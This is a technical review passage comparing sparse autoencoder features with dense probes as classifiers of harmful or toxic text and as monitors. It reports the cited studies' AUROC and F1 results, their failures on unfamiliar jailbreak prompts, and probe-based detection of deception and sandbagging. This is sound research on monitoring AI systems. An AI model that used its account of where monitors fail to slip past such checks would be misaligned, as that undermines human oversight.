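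The best single feature did much worse and failed to fit even the training set, so overfitting cannot explain the result. The harmless tasks may be part of the reason. A feature for weapons would probably fire both on a request for help building a weapon and on a request to count the words in that text. If the feature reaches the same value on both prompts, no threshold can separate them. A feature for harmful intent could separate them, but the SAEs evidently had no feature that captured it cleanly.

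Smith and colleagues then trained k-sparse probes with between 2 and 50 features. They selected the features in two ways. One method kept the features whose average value differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. The other used an L1 penalty to reduce the number of features to about $k$, then refitted the weights without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

The $k$-sparse probes with five or more features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, though a small gap usually remained. The team reports that a probe with about 20 features fit the training set, and it also did well on unseen prompts from the same distribution. On out-of-distribution prompts, the $k$-sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe with either number of features.

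The sparse probes did almost as well as the dense probe on familiar data but fell behind it on unfamiliar data, where the team had predicted they would have an advantage.

The dense probe's score was so close to perfect that no classifier could have beaten it by more than about 0.001, so the SAE features could at best have effectively tied with it. A harder test, on which the dense probe made more mistakes, could show a clear advantage for either method. Using a single layer may also favour the dense probe. If no feature at layer 20 matches harmful intent, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related directions, which a single-feature detector cannot do.

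### Finetuning the autoencoder on chat data

The first results were disappointing enough that the team suspected a problem with its SAEs. These came from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2. The team had trained the chat model's SAEs on that model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts. It included none of the model's own replies, so the SAEs might have lacked features specific to conversations.

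Smith and colleagues tried training new SAEs on chat data alone and finetuning the existing ones on it. Both helped about equally, and they used finetuning for the main results because it was easier. They estimated that finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The best single feature improved considerably and sometimes came close to the dense probe even on the out-of-distribution set, but did not match it.

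Several variations on finetuning made no clear difference. In one, the team reset some features to random values, in case they all already represented other concepts. In another, it added the classifier's prompts to the SAE's training data. At Anthropic, by contrast, oversampling biology text had improved the classifier on most test sets. Scale may explain the different results, since a few thousand prompts contain far less text than a training mix made up largely of biology. Smith and colleagues also suspect that their experiment was too noisy to detect small improvements.

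Finetuning with reset features improved the probes' detection but could lower the SAE's score on an automated interpretability test, in which a language model predicts a feature's values from a description of it. The reset features had less time to train than the ones they replaced, which may explain the lower score.

### What the reconstructions lost

A k-sparse probe can fail because it uses too few features, or because the SAE has lost information that no selection of features can restore. To separate these causes, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions $\hat{x}$, which combine all the active features. Such probes are impractical as monitors, but they have no limit on the number of features. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was than for a probe on raw activations:

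| SAE | Training set | In-distribution test set | Out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstructions worked almost as well as the raw activations. On unfamiliar data, the loss in AUROC was about 27 times as large for the original SAE and 16 times as large for the finetuned one. A loss of 0.048 lowers the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.951, which means that roughly 49 in every 1,000 pairs are ranked wrongly. A developer who tested only on familiar data would not notice this larger loss.

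Smith and colleagues take the loss as a sign that SAEs discard information about harmful intent. This is plausible, but the reconstructions might still contain the information, and the probe might have learned a direction that works only on the training distribution. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If that probe reached 0.999 on held-out prompts, the information would still be there. A developer who has only the original training data would get the same poor result either way.

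Finetuning closed about half the gap between the feature probes and the dense probe, but it reduced the out-of-distribution loss by only about a fifth. This suggests that finetuning helped mainly by concentrating information about harmful intent in fewer features, and less by preserving more of that information. The comparison is rough because the one-half figure is the team's overall estimate.

### Why sparse probes may generalise worse

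Smith and colleagues distinguish the true signal, which holds on all data, from spurious correlations, such as the question marks, and from noise, which is specific to individual training examples. Both kinds of probe were almost perfect on unseen prompts from the training distribution, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal, and the team offers four possible explanations.

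#### A concept with many parts

Harmful intent may depend on hundreds of small considerations. The team had assumed that a few concepts could express it, such as danger, violence and the typical language of jailbreaks. If it does depend on hundreds of considerations, a short list of features could not capture it, even with a perfect SAE, but a dense probe could add up all the considerations in one direction.

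Part of the difficulty may be that "harmful" is a vague term whose meaning depends on the labelers' values. But the team points out that this makes the dense probe's success surprising, because a probe trained on one dataset should not do so well on the others if they defined harm very differently.

#### Poorly learned or missing directions

The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly. The improvement from finetuning supports this explanation, since finetuning changed the SAE but not the model's activations.

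In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied the problem using artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They made each activation by adding up a few concept directions, trained SAEs on these activations, and tested classifiers on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. A familiar kind of harmful request combined with an unfamiliar jailbreak presents a similar challenge.

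The researchers used an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation. With the true directions, accuracy on the new combinations was about 0.97. When they gave the algorithm the SAE's learned directions instead, it recovered the concepts hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder. They conclude that the learned directions were the main problem, so a better encoder alone would not have solved it.

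The artificial data do not fully reproduce DeepMind's findings. With up to 500 concepts, a dense probe reached an accuracy of about 0.83 on the new combinations, whereas DeepMind's dense probe did almost as well on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran experiments on a smaller Gemma 2 model, in which SAE features did slightly worse than raw activations. But these experiments used familiar data and ordinary topics such as news and product reviews, so they do not explain why SAE features did poorly on new jailbreaks in DeepMind's tests.

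The SAE may also be missing some directions altogether. The probe would then have to approximate them with other features, and an approximation that works on the training prompts may fail on others. The loss in the reconstructions is consistent with this, as is Anthropic's finding that even a very large general-purpose SAE had few features specific to bioweapons.

#### Spurious features

The SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as the true signal. Limiting a probe to a few features then reduces the number of cues it can use but does not make it choose the right ones. The limit could even make the probe rely more on spurious patterns. Representing a question mark takes only one feature, while representing harmful intent may take many, in which case a probe limited to a few features gets more accuracy per feature from the punctuation. Smith and colleagues had removed the spurious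 cues they knew about, but others may have remained.

Better SAEs would help if the directions are wrong or missing, and a developer could remove spurious features from the list. If harmful intent really has hundreds of parts, neither change would be enough to make a very short list work. Smith and colleagues suspect that several of these problems occurred together, but their experiment does not show how much each contributed.

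### Disagreement over what the experiment tested

In the discussion of the results, Marks argued that they provide little evidence about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into understandable features, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He had seen no strong reason to expect that they would, and he considered the negative result a limitation of interpretability more generally.

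Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, disagreed. He would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had come close to the dense probe, but he thought the size of the gap meant that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model, or the SAEs are not good enough to find it. He argued that this counts against SAEs in practice, because developers need to detect harmful intent.

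Both arguments have some merit. Either a bad SAE or a wrong assumption about sparsity could explain the k-sparse results. However, the probes on reconstructions weren't limited to a few features and still did worse on unfamiliar data, which is harder to explain by sparsity alone.

#### Selecting features by meaning

Marks thought a fairer test of interpretability would have people decide which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. DeepMind selected the features for its k-sparse probes automatically, using the training labels. This favours any feature that separates the training data, including a spurious one.

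Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried something similar with principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios to detect deceptive responses from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, then tested the probes on three other datasets.

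For each of 100 components, a language model compared the training examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference and rated how well it was likely to transfer. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on a dataset about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The third dataset was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well on it.

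When Yoo and Skapars instead kept the components with the largest weights in a probe fitted to the training data, the results were about as poor as with the full activations. This supports the idea that selecting components by training labels can retain cues that fail to transfer, and that selecting them by meaning can avoid some of those cues. But Yoo and Skapars used only one model and one training dataset, and no SAE features. Their ordinary probes also had much more room to improve than DeepMind's.

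#### The model's concept and the benchmark's

Another commenter suggested that an SAE might find a concept that the model uses but that differs slightly from the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A dense probe learns from the benchmark's labels, so it would score higher even if the SAE gave a more faithful picture of the model. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse a request.

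This is a reasonable defence of using SAEs to study models, but a weaker defence of using their features as inputs to a harm classifier. An operator usually has to enforce a particular definition of harm and needs a detector that matches it, even where the model's own concept of harm is different.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority, at least for now. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. But they said their own probing results were not enough to justify this change. Other studies had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

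The Google DeepMind team still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour in models and for finding faults in datasets, and said they might return to the research if its main problems became easier to solve. They advised others working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more time finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the benchmark study by Kantamneni and colleagues, similarly says that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

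Smith and colleagues also cautioned against assuming that dense probes will beat SAE features on every unfamiliar dataset. They were more confident that dense probes would be useful, and expected developers to find many ways to use them as monitors that need little compute to detect unsafe behaviour in the most advanced models.

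## Two benchmark studies that reached opposite results

The results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each come from a small number of tasks. Two academic studies covered more datasets, but their results conflict. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that classifiers of safety-related text performed better with SAE features than with raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAE features on 113 datasets. Both studies used Google's Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope SAEs, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference.

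Neither study tested how well classifiers detect harmful responses. Their harm-related datasets consist mainly of user prompts and online comments. The activations come from a Gemma model reading finished text that it did not write.

### Classifying with every feature

Gallifant and colleagues took activations from an early, a middle and a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and the chat version of the 9B model. For the two 9B models, these were layers 9, 20 and 31. The narrow SAEs had about 16,000 features and the wide ones had 65,000 or 131,000, with roughly 100 active on each token.

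The study used nine text datasets. Four concern safety: toxic comments in several languages, questions about elections, unsafe instructions and jailbreak prompts. The others include banking queries and opinions on abortion.

Instead of max-pooling, the researchers added up each feature's values over all tokens. They then binarised the totals, replacing each one with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise:

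$$F_j = \sum_t f_j(x_t), \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_j > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature can pass this threshold with one strong value or with many weak ones. For example, a value of 0.2 at each of six tokens adds up to 1.2. Long texts therefore tend to switch on more features than short ones.

A logistic regression with an L2 penalty then took all the features as inputs. The researchers compared it with a dense probe on the last token's raw activation and with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words, gives rare ones more weight and ignores their order. They scored every classifier by cross-validation, training on four fifths of a dataset and testing on the rest, so the results are in-distribution.

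The main measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. It penalizes false alarms more heavily than ordinary F1 does. For example, on a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 but a macro F1 of 0.33.

Classifiers using SAE features reached a macro F1 above 0.8, and the averages for the two larger models were above 0.85. Middle layers usually worked best. The binarised features beat both baselines on average, so the classifier lost little by ignoring how strongly each feature fired. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token sometimes improved results slightly, but only when the features were not binarised.

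Wider SAEs gave lower scores, especially when the features were not binarised. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that features in wide SAEs may distinguish classes less well. Overfitting is another possible reason, because a regression on 131,000 features has to fit eight times as many weights as one on 16,000 from the same number of labelled examples.

The success of such a classifier shows that the features together contain useful information, but an operator could not check 131,000 weights by hand.

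#### Toxic comments in five languages

The most detailed results are for toxic comments in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese. With Gemma 2 9B, a classifier trained and tested on English had an F1 of 0.969. The table gives the results for the other languages, along with the overlap between the 20 most important features for English and the 20 for each language. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists.

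| Test language | F1 when trained on that language | F1 when trained on English | Overlap with English features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

An overlap of 0.237 means about eight of the 20 features were the same, and an overlap of 0.061 means about two. Transfer was better where more features were shared, and the order was the same for the chat model. This pattern would be expected if some toxicity features respond to a concept and others to the words of one language, though four languages are too few to establish a rule. Translating the comments into English made almost no difference. The Qwen Team also tested transfer between languages, using a rule with far fewer features.

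The advantage of SAE features over raw activations is much less clear here. In an experiment that varied the amount of training data, Gallifant and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 for all binarised features and 0.80–0.85 for raw activations. But their results by layer, which apparently average over training and test languages, show almost no difference. At layer 20 of the 9B model, SAE features scored 0.794 and raw activations 0.792. On the original comments, features scored higher in three of the six combinations of model and layer, and the largest difference was 0.014.

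Gallifant and colleagues found that ten features did nearly as well as the full set. They chose the ten whose average totals differed most between toxic and harmless comments. On the 9B model, a classifier using these features scored 0.76 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 31, compared with 0.794 and 0.766 for the full set. Using 20 or 50 features gave the same results to two decimal places. This is more encouraging than the headline result for an operator who wants a readable detector.

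#### Predicting a larger model's mistakes

Gallifant and colleagues also describe transfer from the 2B model to the 9B chat model. In this experiment, they tested whether features from the small model could predict if the large model would answer a factual question correctly. They did not move a harm classifier from one model to the other.

The large model answered the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini marked the answers. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the marks from the features that the question and any accompanying passage activated in the small model. With the correct passage, macro F1 was above 0.8. It fell by about 20% when the passage was missing or altered. Features from the small model predicted the marks about as well as the large model's own features.

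This is useful for monitoring, because a small model takes less compute to run and could flag questions on which a large one is likely to fail. However, the classifier used only the input, so it may have learned only which questions are hard, and nothing specific to the large model. The result does not establish that features from a small model can detect harm in a larger model's text.

### Four conditions that should favour sparse features

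Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help most where ordinary probes struggle. They therefore tested four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of the examples in the positive class.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Covariate shift:** test examples that differ from the training data, such as translations or altered names, for eight of the datasets.

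The 113 datasets test SAE features on a wide range of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Only three are directly about harmful language (one on toxicity in conversations with chatbots and two on hateful or offensive posts), so the study is a narrow test of harm detection.

The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where the baselines did best. The researchers ranked features by the difference in their average value between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Performance rose with the number of features on almost every dataset. SAE width made little difference. Narrower SAEs did very slightly better, a milder effect than the decline with width that Gallifant and colleagues report.

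Kantamneni and colleagues used stronger baselines than the other study did. Besides a dense probe, they used a regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all trained on raw activations. They tried ten settings for each.

#### Adding an arrow to the quiver

A developer who already has five methods needs to know whether a sixth would improve the result. Kantamneni and colleagues call their test of this a "quiver of arrows". Let $P$ be the set of baseline methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes. For any set of methods $M$, let $m^*(M)$ be the method with the highest AUROC on the validation data. The gain from SAE probes is then

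$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(P \cup S)\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(P)\big)$$

The gain is zero when a baseline has the best validation score. It is negative when an SAE probe has the best validation score but does worse than the best baseline on the test data. Selecting by validation score prevents researchers from trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

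With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but performance fell slightly on average. With scarce or imbalanced data, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any setting. The researchers obtained similar results on Llama 3.1 8B, except on a few datasets where SAE probes helped.

The test is demanding because chance can influence which method wins. With 1,024 examples, only about 205 are available for validation, and including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the problem with including several probes, but SAE probes also did worse in direct comparisons that involved no selection between methods.

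Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers directly compared one SAE probe with a dense probe in each condition. The dense probe did better on average. The covariate shift result agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that sparse probes fell further behind on unfamiliar prompts.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether removing spurious features would help. OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This improved AUROC on new data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on a third. The gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift to new data, so spurious features did not cause most of that loss. For at least one task, even the relevant feature did not work on the new data.

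#### One feature and the mislabelled sentences

The most favourable result for a single feature came from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature fired on clearly ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled as grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label for about 25% of them.

On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature beat a probe with 128 features, which clearly beat the dense probe, probably because more flexible classifiers can learn the labellers' mistakes. Datasets of harmful text also contain doubtful labels, so the same advantage might appear there.

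However, this comparison favours any classifier that disagrees with the original labels. All the methods had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the single feature must have made more mistakes on the other sentences. The dense probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences, so a developer could have found the problem without an SAE.

### How the baseline can reverse the result

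Gallifant and colleagues combined SAE features from all tokens but took raw activations from the last token only. Their comparison therefore changes both the type of input and the amount of text that the classifier can use directly. The SAE classifier receives the feature for a toxic phrase even when the phrase is in the middle of a comment, but the probe on raw activations can detect the phrase only if the model has carried the information forward to the last token.

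Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters. They max-pooled SAE features over all tokens and compared them with a dense probe on the last token, as well as with a better baseline, an attention-based probe. This probe learns two directions in the space of raw activations. One direction, $v$, scores each token, and the other, $q$, decides how much each token counts:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

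The weights $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1. In the earlier example, two tokens have the activations (3, 3) and (1, 0), and the concept is the first entry minus the second. Pooling the raw entries separately lost the concept. With $v = (1, -1)$, the tokens score 0 and 1. With $q = (3, -3)$, the second token receives about 95% of the weight, so the probe returns about 0.95. The attention-based probe can therefore detect a concept at a single token, much as a max-pooled feature can. It also learns its own direction from the labels, so it does not depend on the SAE having the right one. For Gemma 2 9B, it has 7,168 weights, twice as many as an ordinary dense probe.

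SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Max-pooling the SAE features raised this to 19.6%, and adding the attention-based probe to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60 datasets, but their published results table has 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46.

On the one hate-speech dataset in the table, SAE features outperform raw activations only if the attention-based probe is left out of the comparison. The best SAE probe reached an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.722 for the dense probe on the last token and 0.812 for the attention-based probe, both of which use raw activations.

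Another reason for the low win rates is that many of the tasks were easy. On 21 of the 46 datasets, the dense probe on the last token already had an AUROC of at least 0.99, so SAE features could barely improve on it. The four remaining wins may be real advantages for SAE features on those tasks.

#### Whether the two sets of baselines fit this explanation

The baselines partly support the explanation. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, Gallifant and colleagues compared whole-text features with a last-token probe.

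However, the bag-of-words baseline used the whole text and still lost to SAE features, so access to every token is not enough on its own to match them. Word counts do lack most of the information about meaning that a language model represents. On toxic comments, SAE features had almost no advantage in the results by layer, even though the mismatch was present. Gallifant and colleagues' main charts use the average of the best last-token result on each task across the three models, so the baseline was not chosen to be weak.

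The studies also differ in their datasets and in the number of features they used. Kantamneni and colleagues tried binarising max-pooled features at a threshold of 1, which made results worse, but this did not fully reproduce Gallifant and colleagues' method. They kept 128 features instead of all of them, and took the maximum instead of the sum. Neither study includes the decisive experiment, which would be to run an attention-based probe on the safety datasets that Gallifant and colleagues used.

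### Random features as a control

Even a fair comparison with raw activations does not show whether the choice of features matters. Each feature is a direction in activation space, so a large random set of features can preserve a lot of general information about the text. If random features do as well as selected ones, the classifier's success is weak evidence about the concepts attached to the selected features.

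*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) included such a control in a study of errors on multiple-choice questions. The study tested Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on eight datasets. The classifier used features at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would choose a wrong answer. It was adapted from HalluSAE, a hallucination detection method, and selected 100 features by how directly each one pushed the model towards the correct or the wrong answer.

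The selected features had an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random sets of 100 active features. Selection ranked only 14 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. Without the random sets for comparison, 0.775 might have looked like evidence that the method had found features for error.

The selected features also depended on irrelevant details. Nourbakhsh and colleagues ranked every feature by its association with four possible sources of bias: the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and general properties of the text. They counted a feature as high-risk if it was above the 80th percentile on any of the four. If the four rankings were independent, about 59% of all features would be high-risk, but 95.5% of the features in the classifier were.

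These results concern factual errors, which may leave a weaker and more widely spread signal than harmful language does, so they do not show that random features would detect harm nearly as well as selected ones.

### One, 20 and 100 features on ordinary text

Random features did much worse on simpler tasks. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested classifiers on four datasets: film reviews, product reviews, news topics and emotions. They trained their own top-k SAEs on Wikipedia text, averaged each feature over up to 64 tokens, and selected the features whose firing was most informative about the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. The dense probe used raw activations averaged over the same tokens.

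| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense probe | 20 random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 47.1 |

Increasing the number of features from one to 20 made the largest difference. For Gemma 2 9B, it added 17.1 percentage points, and going from 20 to 100 added another 4.1. The dense probe was still 2.5 points ahead. Both methods averaged over the same tokens, so the mismatch in the study by Gallifant and colleagues cannot explain this gap.

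The figures for one feature probably understate how well a single-feature detector would do on a yes-or-no question, because the news dataset has four classes and the emotion dataset has six, and one number cannot separate that many classes well. Random guessing would average roughly 35% over the four datasets, so even the random features captured some information.

In this test, 20 selected features beat 20 random ones by 27 to 34 points, depending on the model, whereas selection barely helped in the multiple-choice study. Part of the reason may be that 100 random features preserve more information than 20. The tasks also differ. A few features can represent a news topic or a positive opinion, while the signs of a coming error may be spread over many. Experiments are needed to determine which case harmful text resembles more, and the answer may differ between a slur and detailed instructions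 for a weapon.

Delisle and Tan also show how much pooling affects accuracy. With 20 features from Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 79.8% when they averaged over tokens and 69.1% when they used the last token. This 10.7-point difference is larger than the 6.6-point difference between the 20 averaged features and the dense probe. Averaging over tokens for only one of the two methods can therefore affect a comparison more than the choice between features and raw activations.

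Their main experiment removed one dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE. This reduced the reconstruction error on the rest of the activation by up to 33.9%, but changed average accuracy with 20 features by less than one point. Better reconstruction does not reliably produce a better classifier, and Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found no statistically significant improvement in probing from newer designs when they compared eight types of SAE.

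### Comparisons that a claim of advantage needs

SAE features can score higher for several reasons unrelated to the SAE. Ruling out each reason requires a different comparison, and none of the three studies in the table made all of these comparisons.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations pooled over the same tokens | The features cover more of the text | No | Yes, with learned weights | Yes, with a simple average |
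| An equal number of random features | Almost any features would work | No | No | Yes |
| Word counts or text length | Surface properties are enough | Yes, word counts | No | No |
| Text that differs from the training data | The classifier relies on accidental patterns | Yes, other languages | Yes, eight datasets | No |

Text length should be checked separately. Kantamneni and colleagues found one feature with an AUROC of about 0.99 on three news datasets, where it was only responding to the length of the text. An automatic description linked the feature to mathematical and programming notation, so its label would not have revealed the problem. Harmful answers are often much longer than refusals, so a detector could also succeed on a dataset of responses by relying on length.

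The methods also need equal tuning, so researchers who try several layers, widths and pooling rules for SAE features should try as many options for raw activations and choose between them on validation data. For a claim about a small set of features, they should fix the number in advance or report results for several sizes, because a method that succeeds with 131,000 features may not succeed with ten. To support a claim about harmful outputs, they should do all of this on labelled responses, including harmless answers of similar length.

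## Qwen-Scope's toxicity rule built from a few features

In *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026), the Qwen Team uses labelled texts only to choose the features for a toxicity classifier. The classifier flags any text on which at least one of these features fires. It learns no weights, unlike most of the classifiers discussed so far, which learn them from labelled texts even when they use only a few features.

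The texts are short, human-written passages such as online comments. The activations come from running Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on the finished texts. Both are base models, which have had no training as chat assistants.

### Selecting features and applying the rule

The SAE at one layer encodes every token of a text. Feature $j$ counts as firing on the text if its value exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$ at any token:

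$$h_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_t f_j(x_t) > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Qwen Team set $\epsilon$ to 0, so even a very weak activation counts. Each feature then receives a score, its firing rate on toxic texts minus its firing rate on clean ones:

$$\Delta_j = P(h_j = 1 \mid \text{toxic}) - P(h_j = 1 \mid \text{clean})$$

The $K$ features with the highest scores form the set $S$, and the rule is

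$$\hat{y} = \max_{j \in S} h_j$$

The result is 1, for toxic, if any selected feature fires, and 0 otherwise.

For a single feature, $\Delta_j$ is recall minus the false positive rate. Suppose one feature fires on 90% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones, and another fires on 78% of toxic texts and 1% of clean ones. Their scores are 0.80 and 0.77, so the rule would use the first, whose false positive rate is ten times higher. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless would probably prefer the second.

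The method does not require anyone to interpret the features in advance, so an operator who traces an alarm to a feature may still have to work out what that feature responds to.

The Qwen Team used 13 languages: English, Russian, Ukrainian, German, Spanish, Amharic, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Italian, French, Tatar and Japanese. For each language, it selected features on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and tested the rule on another 500 of each. It repeated the selection at each layer, using SAEs with about 32,000 features for the smaller model and 65,000 for the larger.

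### What an F1 above 0.90 means

The team tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 features per layer. For both models, the best F1 on the held-out English texts was above 0.90. The best layers were in a narrow band from the middle to the later part of each model. Using more than a very small number of features helped little.

The Qwen Team reports F1 but not recall, precision or the false positive rate. With equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ give

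$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + F}$$

A recall of 90% with a false positive rate of 10% is one pair that gives an F1 of 0.90. In this case, the rule would catch 450 of the 500 toxic texts and wrongly flag 50 of the 500 clean ones. Other pairs give the same F1:

| Recall | False positive rate | Clean texts flagged, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0% | 0 |
| 85% | 4% | 20 |
| 90% | 10% | 50 |
| 95% | 16% | 80 |
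| 100% | 22% | 110 |

A classifier with an F1 of 0.90 could therefore wrongly flag none of the clean texts or more than a fifth of them. The difference matters more in real traffic, where toxic texts are usually much rarer than in this test.

The Qwen Team kept the threshold $\epsilon$ at 0, so its results do not show how many false alarms a higher threshold would remove or how far recall would fall.

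### What each additional feature costs

Adding features to an OR-rule also adds their false alarms. For example, suppose ten features each fire on 1% of clean texts, independently of one another. The chance that none fires on a clean text is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90.4%, so the rule flags about 9.6% of clean texts.

Real features are not independent. The selection method picks features that respond to the same kind of text, so a harmless comment that quotes an insult could trigger several of them at once. A long text also gives every feature more chances to fire. Because the false alarms overlap, the rule would flag fewer than 9.6% of clean texts.

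Overlap also limits the gain in recall. If one feature fires on 85% of toxic texts and another on 50%, the two together catch 92.5% when they fire independently, but only 85% when the second fires solely on texts the first already catches.

The Qwen Team concludes from the small gains that a few highly selective features carry most of the toxicity signal. But the additional features might be near-duplicates, or they might catch more toxic texts while raising enough false alarms to leave F1 almost unchanged. Firing rates for the individual features would help distinguish these explanations.

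F1 on a balanced test set also penalizes false alarms quite lightly. Adding a feature raises F1 whenever the share of toxic texts among those it newly flags exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.90, a feature would raise the score even if only 46% of the texts it newly flagged were toxic. A developer who chooses the number of features by F1 may therefore accept features that would mostly produce false alarms in practice.

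The problem is likely to be worse for long model responses than for short comments. Suppose a feature fires by mistake on one token in 10,000, independently at each token. It would fire on about 1% of clean 100-token texts and 9.5% of clean 1,000-token texts. With ten such independent features, the rule would flag about 63% of clean 1,000-token responses. Real errors cluster, so the actual figure would probably be lower, but a false positive rate measured on short comments is still a poor estimate of the rate on long responses.

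### Choosing and combining layers

The F1 above 0.90 comes from the layer that did best on the test texts. Testing four feature counts at each layer gave 112 combinations for the smaller model and 144 for the larger. Picking the best one by its test score makes F1 slightly higher than it would be on new texts. With 1,000 test texts, chance alone moves F1 by about 0.01, so the effect on the English result is probably small.

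The Qwen Team also tested a way to choose the layer without looking at the test texts. It takes the highest feature score at each layer,

$$d^{(\ell)} = \max_j \Delta_j^{(\ell)}$$

and uses the layer where this value is largest. In other words, the single feature that best separates the selection texts determines the layer. In the examples for English, Russian, French and Chinese, this was usually the best layer on the test texts or very close to it. A developer can therefore get most of the performance without testing every layer, and the resulting score is a fairer estimate of how the rule would do on new texts from the same source.

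The team then combined layers by ranking them by $d^{(\ell)}$, taking the best feature from each of the top few, and flagging a text if any of these features fired. Combining layers generally helped more in languages where a single layer worked poorly. Several moderately useful features can catch different toxic texts, but when one feature is already strong, it leaves fewer for the others to catch.

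These gains may also be somewhat overstated, because they come from the best multi-layer combination for each language. Combining layers takes more computation, because a full top-k encoder has to run at each selected layer.

### Using English features in other languages

In a harder test, the Qwen Team selected features on English texts and applied them unchanged to the other languages. The features worked well for several European languages, including Russian and French, but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The larger model's features transferred better and more consistently, and its best layers were deeper.

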